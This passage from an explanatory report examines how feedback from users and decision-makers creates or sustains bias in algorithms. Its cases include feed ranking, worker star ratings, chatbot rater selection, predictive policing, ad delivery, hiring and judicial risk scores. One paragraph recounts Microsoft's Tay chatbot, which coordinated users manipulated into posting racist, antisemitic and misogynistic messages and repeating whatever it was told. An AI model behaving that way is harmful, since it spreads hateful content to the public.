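Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of content people click on more or less than they would like, and correct the rankings. This would reduce discrimination only if people's considered preferences were less prejudiced than their clicks.

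*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement, with the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users were less keen on the political tweets the algorithm chose than on those in the chronological feed, so their clicks were a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

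But when Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated wishes, users saw fewer from their political opponents. People may deliberately prefer their own political side, even if on reflection they don't prefer friends of their own race. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained more tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

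Users' slower responses can also mislead a platform. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in the posts that X, formerly Twitter, promoted to them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. If a feed should reflect its users' stated values, X was serving Democrats worse than Republicans.

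Users' likes and reposts generally matched their values, but Democrats' replies did not, perhaps because they were arguing with posts they disliked. X's ranking formula gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm therefore learned to show Democrats more posts they would object to. They have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their records of personal engagement came from only 149 people.

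A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that the ranking itself changes what people see. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a study of 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent compared with a chronological feed before the 2024 presidential election, and by nearly 80 percent after it. This confirms that ranking posts by users' expected responses can distort a feed, but the experiment did not test whether the distortion particularly affected people of a given race, sex or religion.

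### How star ratings affected pay

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles measured a more direct loss on an online platform that matched customers with workers for home repairs and similar jobs. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that their data covered 100,759 jobs in the United States and Canada and nearly 70,000 customer ratings. The platform switched without warning from a scale of one to five stars to a thumbs up or thumbs down, which let the researchers compare the effects of the two scales.

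| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the five-star scale | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Jobs rated five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Jobs rated thumbs up after the switch | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Under the five-star system, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* explains that a lower average rating reduced a worker's share of the revenue from later jobs, so a gap of only 0.07 stars could noticeably affect income. After the switch, the ratings gap almost disappeared, and white and non-white workers who joined under the new system earned the same for the same job.

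The researchers think a five-star scale leaves room for subtle prejudice. A customer can give a non-white worker four stars for good work and still feel the rating is favourable. But about 85 percent of customers gave five stars, so four stars counted as a low mark. With only two options, the same customer would have to call good work bad to mark the worker down.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account of the study, describes further experiments that tested this explanation with online participants and invented workers. It reports that participants with what psychologists call modern racist beliefs, meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Their beliefs had less effect when they could choose only thumbs up or thumbs down.

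The Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings* reports that the gap also shrank when participants kept the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or not.

### Did the ratings reflect quality?

The lower ratings might instead have reflected slightly worse work. The change of scale cannot rule this out, because a two-point scale hides real differences in quality as well as prejudice. Suppose customers are unprejudiced and, in every 100 jobs, one group does 87 excellently, 9 adequately and 4 badly, while another does 83 excellently, 13 adequately and 4 badly. If customers give five stars only for excellent work, the groups receive them for 87 and 83 percent of their jobs. If customers give a thumbs up for anything adequate or better, both groups receive one for 96 percent of their jobs, and the gap disappears.

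The follow-up experiments are better evidence against this explanation. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* reports that participants rated workers of different races whose performance was equivalent, so quality could not explain the lower ratings for non-white workers. The lower ratings were also connected with participants' racial beliefs, as one would expect if prejudice caused them. These experiments show that prejudice can create the pattern found on the platform, but not that it accounted for the whole nine-cent gap in earnings.

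*Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems* (Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) reports four earlier experiments that found no significant bias by race or gender. Participants rated simulated freelance work, such as a critique of a student's essay, shown with a photograph of the supposed worker. Their ratings differed clearly between good and bad work. The researchers calculated that any bias was very likely below 0.2 stars. That limit is almost three times the gap on the home-services platform, so the two studies do not contradict each other. A difference too small for an experiment to detect can still reduce someone's pay if the platform applies it to every job.

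The home-services study covered only male workers on one platform, but its findings may apply more widely. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes research at a national US restaurant chain that also found evidence of racial and gender discrimination in customers' feedback.

### When users misuse feedback deliberately

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations. Some users coordinated to send it racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages, and within hours Tay was posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the offensive posts did not involve learning, because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to. Tay is poor evidence about the effects of ordinary feedback, because most people give such feedback sincerely.

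### Whose ratings shape a chatbot?

Developers of modern chatbots collect responses more selectively. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these predictions to help select replies for the chatbot to learn from. Because users' responses were noisy, the engineers relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared alternative replies.

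The same signal can mean different things for different groups. Suppose a chatbot often misunderstands people who write in a regional dialect, so they send another message to explain what they meant. A system that rewards continued conversation could count each correction as a sign that the conversation is going well, though nobody has shown that this happened at Meta.

People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that satisfied and dissatisfied users are more likely to press a feedback button than neutral ones. If some groups respond more often than others, their preferences will count for more.

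Suppose a chatbot has 700 users in group A and 300 in group B, and must choose between a casual and a formal style. 60 percent of group A prefer the casual style, compared with 20 percent of group B. Overall, 520 of the 1,000 users prefer the formal style, so the chatbot should use it. But suppose only 10 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B give ratings. If the raters have the same preferences as the rest of their group, 45 of the 85 ratings will favor the casual style, and a chatbot that follows the ratings will choose it.

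| | Users | Prefer casual style | People who give ratings | Raters who prefer casual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 420 | 70 | 42 |
| Group B | 300 | 60 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 85 | 45 (53%) |

Most raters prefer the casual style, although most users prefer the formal one. Every rating is honest, and the raters in each group are typical of its members. The developers could correct the result by giving each rating from group B twice the weight, but only if they knew each rater's group and how often members of each group responded.

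To reduce uneven coverage, Nie and colleagues at Meta limited any one character to 3 percent of the conversations in their sample and controlled the mix of languages and regions. But a sample that matches the mix of conversations still gives more influence to people who chat more. Meta also reported improvements of up to 19.4 percent in how deeply users engaged with the characters, but that is an average and does not show that every group benefited. Unequal participation is therefore a plausible cause of bias in chatbots, but this evidence does not establish that it has harmed a particular group.

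### Honest judgements, steered results

Equal participation would not solve the problem completely, because what each person judges also matters. In an example from *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), Alice is more likely than Bob to call a chatbot's answers about health unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call its answers about politics unsafe. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, each may well say "safe", but if they swap, each is more likely to say "unsafe". Each person still gives one honest judgement after the swap, but a model trained on those judgements may become more cautious about both subjects.

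The researchers tested this with existing records in which many people had judged the same material. In one experiment, 104 people had judged the safety of a chatbot's answers. The researchers simulated a survey in which each person judged only three of 104 answers, and each answer received three judgements from a fixed mix of men and women. They used people's past judgements to assign each answer to the people most likely to find it unsafe. A model trained on these judgements classified 72.4 percent of new answers as unsafe, compared with 15.6 percent for a model trained on judgements from assignments that ignored past judgements.

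The effect varied greatly. When Liu and colleagues divided the same material differently, the proportion rose from 0 to only 5.0 percent. Two tests with more material gave average increases of 8.9 and 6.1 percentage points, but the margin of error for the smaller increase included zero.

They also showed that a survey's organisers could raise or lower a model's scores by choosing who rates what. In an experiment with 48 people's ratings of danger in road videos, one set of assignments raised the model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100 and another lowered them by 3.5. Choosing half the assignments by a rule that ignored people's judgements reduced the gap between the two models from 7.0 to 2.8 points, without changing how many videos each person rated.

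These experiments simulated an organiser who deliberately steers a model, and they measured changes in the model's judgements, not harm to a group. No one has shown that a chatbot company does this. Still, the experiments show a weakness in checking representation by counting people. If women and men each supply half the ratings, but women mostly rate recipes and men mostly rate medical advice, a chatbot will learn what good medical advice looks like mainly from men. People using a public chatbot rate the answers to their own questions, so this division could arise without anyone planning it.

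## Why can gaps grow or persist when a system learns from its own results?

On the designers' website, some clients' prejudice led the site to rank Bella below Anna, so fewer clients now see Bella's profile. If the site refits its model on their clicks without correcting for each profile's position, it will rank her even lower. Users started this gap, but the site's own rankings now sustain it. Feedback loops can also start from a faulty record or from luck.

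### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on feedback loops and sorts the loops by what a system's decisions change.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies to it | People with accents that a speech recogniser misunderstands stop using it |
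| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts used to judge people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, which affects the next application |
| Model | Which results the model later learns from | An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result that the system is trying to predict | A lender charges a borrower more because default seems likely, and the higher payments make default more likely |

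One decision can start several of these loops. A lender that refuses a loan learns nothing about whether the applicant would have repaid it, and may also discourage similar people from applying. People sometimes respond strategically too, for example by opening several lines of credit to look more creditworthy without becoming better able to repay.

Pagan and colleagues found that a feedback loop can reinforce a bias, preserve it or reduce it. They simulated a website with 1,000 users from two groups and a single video to recommend. In one version, users who did not get the recommendation left and new users replaced them. The group that was less interested in the video shrank from 504 users to 89. Because the site had only one video, this result does not show what would happen on a site with videos for both groups.

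In another version, the groups were equally interested, but the site began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New click data gradually replaced the faulty estimates, and the bias disappeared. A third version learned only from users who had received the recommendation. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor much longer for the other group, whose members seldom received the recommendation.

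### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Some police forces use records of past incidents to decide where to patrol, and the patrols then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop using random draws of coloured balls from an urn.

Suppose a city has two areas, East and West. An urn contains 60 red balls for incidents recorded in East and 40 blue balls for incidents recorded in West. Before each patrol, the police draw a ball, put it back and go to the matching area. If they find an incident, they add another ball of that colour. They don't record incidents in the other area because they aren't there to see them.

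Now suppose crime is equally common in both areas, and a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding an incident in either. In 1,000 patrols, the police would visit East about 600 times and find 60 incidents, and visit West about 400 times and find 40. East would still have 60 percent of the record. The same is true after every single incident, because East's expected share is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6.

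The record therefore does not tend to correct itself, however long the patrols continue. Checking the forecasts against new records would not reveal the problem, because the system predicts that 60 percent of recorded incidents will be in East, and about 60 percent are.

The expected share is an average over many possible histories. In any one city, East's share would drift at first and then settle, most likely between 50 and 70 percent. Chance has more effect when the starting record is short. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, every final split would be equally likely, from almost all patrols in East to almost all in West. A fair and accurate starting record could therefore lead to a large disparity. The loop would be the source of that disparity, whereas with a false 60/40 record it would preserve an error already in the initial training data.

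The result changes when crime rates differ. Suppose patrols find an incident on 11 percent of visits to East and 10 percent of visits to West. If patrols should be proportional to crime, East should get 11 of every 21, or 52.4 percent. But Ensign and colleagues show that all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. Each visit to East adds slightly more to the record than a visit to West, which sends more patrols to East.

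In this simple model, the change is very slow. If the urn started with 50 balls of each colour, East's share would reach about 60 percent only after roughly 7,000 more incidents. The change would be much faster if the police always patrolled the area with more recorded incidents. With a 60/40 record, every patrol would go to East from the first day, and the police would never record another incident in West.

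Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by counting fewer incidents from the area that gets more patrols. When a patrol finds an incident, the police draw a second ball and add the incident to the urn only if that ball belongs to the other area. With a 60/40 record and equal crime rates, 1,000 patrols would have these results on average:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Incidents found | 60 | 40 |
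| Chance that each incident enters the record | 40% | 60% |
| Incidents added to the record | 24 | 24 |

Equal additions gradually move the record towards 50/50. If the rates were 11 and 10 percent, the additions would be in the ratio 11 to 10, so East's share would approach the accurate 52.4 percent.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Suppose residents report 55 incidents a month in East and 50 in West, while patrols would find 110 if all went to East or 100 if all went to West. East's share of the record would then settle at about 54.7 percent, which is far below 100 percent but still exaggerates the difference in crime.

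The correction allows for how often the police visit an area, but not for what they do there. If officers in East record minor offences that they would ignore in West, patrols will record incidents on a higher proportion of visits to East. The corrected system would then estimate that East has more crime.

### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac used real police records to study the problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, to reports of drug crimes in Oakland, California. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the reports were from 2010 and the algorithm grew out of a method for predicting seismic activity after an earthquake.

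Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that police records showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other places. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggest that people of different races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac modified the simulation so that police made extra arrests in the places the algorithm chose, it predicted more and more crime in those places, according to the American Mathematical Society.

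The racial gap in the original simulation came from the existing police records, not from feedback, so it is an example of biased training data. Feedback appeared only after Lum and Isaac assumed that sending police to an area would increase recorded crime there. The assumption is plausible for drug offences, but the simulation could not test whether it held for Oakland's officers.

PredPol also objected that it did not predict drug crimes. A company representative said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that this was because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Critics of the study also pointed out that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But using reports does not remove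 the problem for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police. The loop should be weaker for burglary or car theft, which victims often report themselves.

Evidence from a real police force is more favourable to the software. Two years later, PredPol's founders studied its use in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup (2021), found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software made the disparity no worse than the analysts did, but the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records.

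Simulations leave out much of what determines whether a loop develops in practice. Officers may ignore the forecasts, and commanders may have other priorities. Patrols may also deter crime, which would reduce incidents in heavily patrolled areas and could partly correct the loop. A police force could measure some of these effects by sending a few patrols to areas chosen at random and comparing what they find.

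### Losing the users a system serves badly

A company can also lose information about a group because its members stop using the product. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), describes the process with a simple rule for each group:

users next month = users now × proportion who stay + new users.

Suppose a voice assistant gains 100 users a month with the majority accent and 25 with a minority accent. If 10 percent of each group leave every month, the groups settle at 1,000 and 250 users, where departures equal arrivals, and the minority group makes up 20 percent of the total. But if the assistant often misunderstands the minority accent and 20 percent of that group leave each month, the group settles at 125 users, or 11 percent of the total. When engineers next refit the model to minimise average error, errors on the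 minority accent will count for about half as much as before. The new model may therefore be worse for that group, and more of its members may leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that a gap can grow even if a system starts out fair. In one simulation, two groups of equal size used a system that was similarly accurate for both. Each group gained 1,000 new users a round, and users left in proportion to the system's errors. One rule worked well for both groups, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. By chance, one group had slightly more data, so the model shifted towards it. In most runs, accuracy for the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

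How engineers measure error affects how easily a small lead grows. As in the skin-tone example, the best single answer is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Suppose a music service must choose one volume for everyone, and 501 users want a setting of 1 while 499 want −1. The mean is 0.002, which suits both groups almost equally, but the median is 1, exactly what the majority wants, even though it leads by only two users. Minimising squared error is therefore safer, but Hashimoto and colleagues show that the balance can still be unstable if users leave readily when errors rise.

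The researchers also tested the idea on 1,000 online participants, who used an autocomplete system to type tweets. Half typed tweets in African-American English and half in what the researchers call Standard American English. The systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the size of each group would change over time.

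The researchers compared the usual method with one that concentrates on the people a model serves worst. This alternative ignores errors below a threshold and squares the amount by which other errors exceed it. With a threshold of 1, for example, errors of 0.5, 2 and 4 would count as 0, 1 and 9. Engineers do not need to know which group anyone belongs to. In the simulation, this method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 and the proportion of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Results for the other tweets were only slightly worse.

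These figures come from what people said they would do after a short task, and the researchers assigned the dialects regardless of how participants wrote. The study shows that the loop is plausible, but does not measure how many users a real company lost. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest errors may not be the groups that face discrimination. The method may also give extra weight to faulty or malicious data, because such data can produce large errors too.

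### Why poor ads last longer beside rarer names

A system can treat groups differently while it is still learning, even if it would treat them alike once it had enough data. In this early period, known as a cold start, a platform has too few responses to judge a new ad. This may help explain a disparity that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found.

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 names on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads supplied by Google. Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some were neutral, but others suggested that the person had an arrest record. On Reuters, names given mainly to Black babies were 25 percent more likely to produce an arrest ad than names given mainly to white babies. An arrest ad also appeared beside Sweeney's own name, although she found no arrest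 record for it in the company's database.

Sweeney could not determine the cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest ads for Black names, but the company said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. Or users might have clicked on arrest ads more often when they appeared beside Black names. Google's system favoured the versions that got the most clicks, so it would then have learned to show arrest ads beside those names more often.

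In *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) combined 62 first names from Sweeney's study with 14 common surnames and removed three combinations that belonged to well-known people. For each of the remaining 865 names, they ran a separate Google campaign with the same ad for federal government jobs. They offered up to $10 per click and ran each campaign for six weeks in 2019.

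| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Average impressions per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Campaigns with a quality score from Google | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

The proportion of campaigns that remained eligible was twice as large for Black names as for white names, apparently because people searched for the Black names less often. Google needs to show an ad several times before it can give it a quality score, which depends partly on how likely users are to click. Whenever Google scored this ad, the score was low. Ads beside names that people searched for less often remained eligible for longer because Google had not collected enough evidence to reject them. Differences in users' responses do not explain the gap, since users clicked at almost the same rate beside Black and white names. Eligibility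 did not differ significantly between Black and white names with similar numbers of searches.

Price may explain some of the gap. Google estimated that advertisers would have to bid $12.15 on average to appear on the first page of results for white names and $11.21 for Black names. When Lambrecht and Tucker accounted for this difference, the gap in eligibility fell from 11.1 to 6.5 percentage points. That reduction of about two-fifths is not negligible, though they conclude that price played only a small part. After they also accounted for the number of searches, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

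Lambrecht and Tucker use an example to explain why slow learning matters. Suppose a platform has to show an objectionable ad to 100 people in a group before rejecting it. In a group of 300 people, 33 percent will see the ad, but in a group of 3,000, only 3 percent will. The platform has treated the groups equally if fairness means that the same number of people in each group should see the ad, but it is biased against the smaller group if fairness means that everyone should have the same chance of avoiding it. Lambrecht and Tucker use the second standard, which they base on work by legal scholars.

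This disparity can arise even when the data are representative. The platform receives fewer responses for rarer names because people search for them less often, and it applies the same test to every ad.

The experiment does not fully explain Sweeney's result. Lambrecht and Tucker gave every name the same harmless ad, whereas Sweeney found differences in the wording of the ads beside different names. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that advertisers' deliberate choices could have contributed. Eligible ads also do not always appear, and 108 of the Black-name campaigns received no impressions, compared with 16 of the white-name campaigns. Excluding these campaigns narrows the difference in eligibility to 18.8 percent against 11.3 percent.

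Slow learning can also benefit a smaller group if the ad is useful. In a second experiment, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information about employment discrimination to people who searched for discrimination against particular religious groups. After one day, the campaigns about Jewish and Muslim people had received 18 and 20 impressions, and Google had given them low quality scores and stopped treating them as eligible. Most campaigns about less frequently searched groups had no more than two impressions each and remained eligible, so the people who searched most often for this help were the first to lose access to the ad. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a platform can reject an ad after about 20 impressions.

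Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could combine data from campaigns that use similar ads. Their 865 name campaigns received about 44,000 impressions in total, which should have been plenty to judge the ad for everyone at once. But combining data can hide real differences. If an ad were useful to a small group but to hardly anyone else, the platform might reject it everywhere.

### Interviewing people the system knows less about

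In the name experiment, ads stayed eligible until Google had evidence against them, so groups with less data were more exposed to poor ads. Employers, by contrast, usually reject applicants unless there is evidence in their favour. An employer may therefore not interview people from a group it has seldom hired, and so it gets no chance to discover that it has underestimated them.

Programmers can break this loop by making a system explore, which means sometimes choosing an uncertain option in order to learn about it. The alternative, exploitation, is to choose whatever looks best on current evidence. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm that balances the two when deciding which job applicants to interview. It gives each applicant a score of the form

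score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 people with a familiar background and hired 80 of them, or 20 percent. It has interviewed only 25 people with an unfamiliar background and hired four, or 16 percent. A system that only exploits what it has learned so far ranks the familiar background higher, even though 25 interviews are weak evidence. If the system adds a bonus of one standard error, a common measure of uncertainty, to each hiring rate, the familiar background scores 22.0 percent and the unfamiliar one 23.3 percent, so the employer interviews more people with the unfamiliar background.

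If the employer hires 22 of the next 100 people it interviews from the less familiar background, their score rises to 24.4 percent and it keeps interviewing them. If it hires only ten, their score falls to 14.0 percent and it goes back to interviewing people from the familiar background. The bonus gives the employer a chance to correct its estimate but does not guarantee jobs to either group. A real system would use many details from each résumé, not just the applicant's background.

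Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, which rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés alone. The algorithm was designed to select people who would receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. It selected stronger candidates by this measure than the company did, and a more diverse group. A conventional algorithm that relied only on past data also improved hiring rates, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

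The comparison suggests that fairness and hiring success need not conflict. But the researchers ran the algorithm on past applications, and the company had no interview results for people it had rejected, so they had to estimate how many of those people would have succeeded. The measure of success also depends on the company's own decisions. If its interviewers were prejudiced, an algorithm that explored would learn which candidates they liked, not necessarily who would do the job best.

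Exploration may be particularly useful when applicants change, because an employer that has stopped interviewing a group cannot notice when that group's members become stronger candidates. In another simulation, Li and colleagues changed applicants' chances of being hired over time and found that algorithms with exploration learned about the changes more effectively.

Exploration also means that some interviews go to people who turn out to be unsuitable, and other applicants lose those places. This is easier to justify for interviews than for medical treatment or police stops, where a mistaken test could injure someone or restrict their freedom.

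### Do fixes last?

A remedy that works when engineers first train a model may stop working once the model starts learning from new results. The European Union's AI Act includes a rule on feedback loops, so developers have a legal reason to check for this. But Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy while a model repeatedly learned from its own results. Twenty-two of these were about recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products, for example.

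Recommender systems can create a feedback loop because people mostly rate what they have seen, and a system mostly shows them what others have rated highly. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* that popular items receive more ratings and a disproportionate share of the high ones. In one collection of film ratings, about 20 percent of the films had around 65 percent of the ratings.

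Mansoury and colleagues replaced each rating with its rank among the ratings for the same item. If nearly everyone gives a popular film five stars, another five-star rating then counts as ordinary. Across six recommendation methods and four datasets, this spread recommendations more evenly among items with almost no loss of accuracy. That could help lesser-known sellers or workers on platforms that recommend them. But the study corrected ratings that people had already given, and the benefit could shrink or grow once users respond to the new recommendations.

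Even studies that follow a model over time often do not measure fairness. Stoecker and colleagues found that 54 percent of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as how often users clicked. The proportion was higher among tests on live platforms, so researchers who have watched real users respond to a remedy have seldom checked whether it made the results fairer.

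## What happens when people act on a prediction or overrule it?

In courts, child-protection offices and many companies, a system advises a professional, who makes the decision. These professionals can create a disparity even if the system never learns anything new. They may reject its advice more often for one group than for another, accept biased advice, or rely on the system in a setting where its predictions are no longer accurate.

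### How unequal overrides create a gap

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Suppose a tool that advises judges on pretrial release recommends releasing 60 of every 100 defendants in both group A and group B. Judges reject its release recommendations 10 percent of the time for group A and 20 percent of the time for group B, so they release 54 people from group A and 48 from group B. An audit of the tool alone would miss this six-point gap.

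Judges can also release people whom the tool would detain. Let r be the share of a group that the tool recommends for release, d the share of those recommendations that judges reject, and u the share of the remaining defendants whom judges release anyway. Then

share released = r × (1 − d) + (1 − r) × u.

In the example, u was zero for both groups. If judges released 15 percent of the group B defendants whom the tool would detain, six more people would be released and both groups would have 54 releases. But defendants with the same recommendation would still have different chances of release depending on their group.

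The original gap is bias if people with the same recommendation should get the same decision. But if judges should use everything they know, the gap might be justified, for instance if more defendants in group B had threatened a witness and the tool had no record of the threats.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail in a phone call of a few minutes, within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail. Court staff score the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested from 0 to 24. Before June 2011, staff could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk", over the phone.

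Under the law, cases that scored below 14 received the new recommendation and higher-scoring cases did not. The law did not change how staff calculated the scores, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could compare the two groups before and after the law. The comparison by race covered about 142,000 cases.

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation raised this chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Across all risk levels, Black defendants ended up 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Judges' discretion accounts for the other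 6 points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone, so the difference does not mean that each judge was harsher towards Black defendants. When Albright's analysis allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

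Suppose two judges each receive 100 recommendations for release. The judge in North rejects 10 of them and the judge in South rejects 30, and neither considers race.

| | White defendants recommended for release | White defendants released | Black defendants recommended for release | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| South | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 140 | 116 (83%) | 60 | 44 (73%) |

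Across the two counties, white defendants are about ten points more likely to be released, although each judge treats both groups alike.

Albright suggests that elected judges use the recommendation as political cover. If someone they release commits a crime, they can point out that they followed the legislature's advice. Judges in more racially mixed counties may feel that this protects them less. But Albright did not test that belief directly, and the link between defendants' race and judges' responses was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural.

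The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. In a revised version of the study, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used them in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for this lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation itself from a 50 percent increase in lenient bail for borderline cases to a 30 to 40 percent increase. The figures for Black and white defendants do not include this correction, so they may partly reflect judges' response to hearing the risk levels.

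### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a score that predicted whether someone convicted of a nonviolent felony, such as a drug offence, theft or fraud, would be convicted of another felony. The state recommended alternatives to jail or prison for people with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after this change, using offenders who were not eligible for a score as a control group.

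The scores influenced judges. Offenders who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations. In a statewide survey, about half said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38 percent said they relied mainly on their own experience.

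Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, although their margin of error did not rule out a 12 percent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the judges who seemed to respond most to the scores, Black defendants' sentences increased by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores. The researchers treat this result as only a warning sign, because these judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

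In an appendix to a later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that Black defendants received sentences about 12.5 percent longer than white defendants with the same score, after controlling for the sentence the state's guidelines recommended and the judge who heard the case. Differences between judges therefore cannot explain this gap, though they explain most of the gap in Kentucky. But the figure covers sentences given after the scores were introduced, and judges had also sentenced Black defendants more harshly before then, so the scores may not have caused the gap.

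Overrides had the opposite effect on age disparities. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to receive high scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict use of the scores would have raised the incarceration rate of offenders under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. In practice it rose by only 4 points, because judges were often lenient with young offenders. This leniency was a bias in favour of the young if sentences should depend only on the risk of reoffending, but if young people are less to blame for their crimes, it corrected a disparity that the scores would have produced.

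A more recent study examined over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, but racial bias persisted. So advice can make judges more lenient overall without making them equally lenient towards each group.

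### Can people recognise biased advice?

Judges often rejected the advice they received. Other people accept advice too readily, so a biased tool can lead even an unprejudiced person to make biased decisions.

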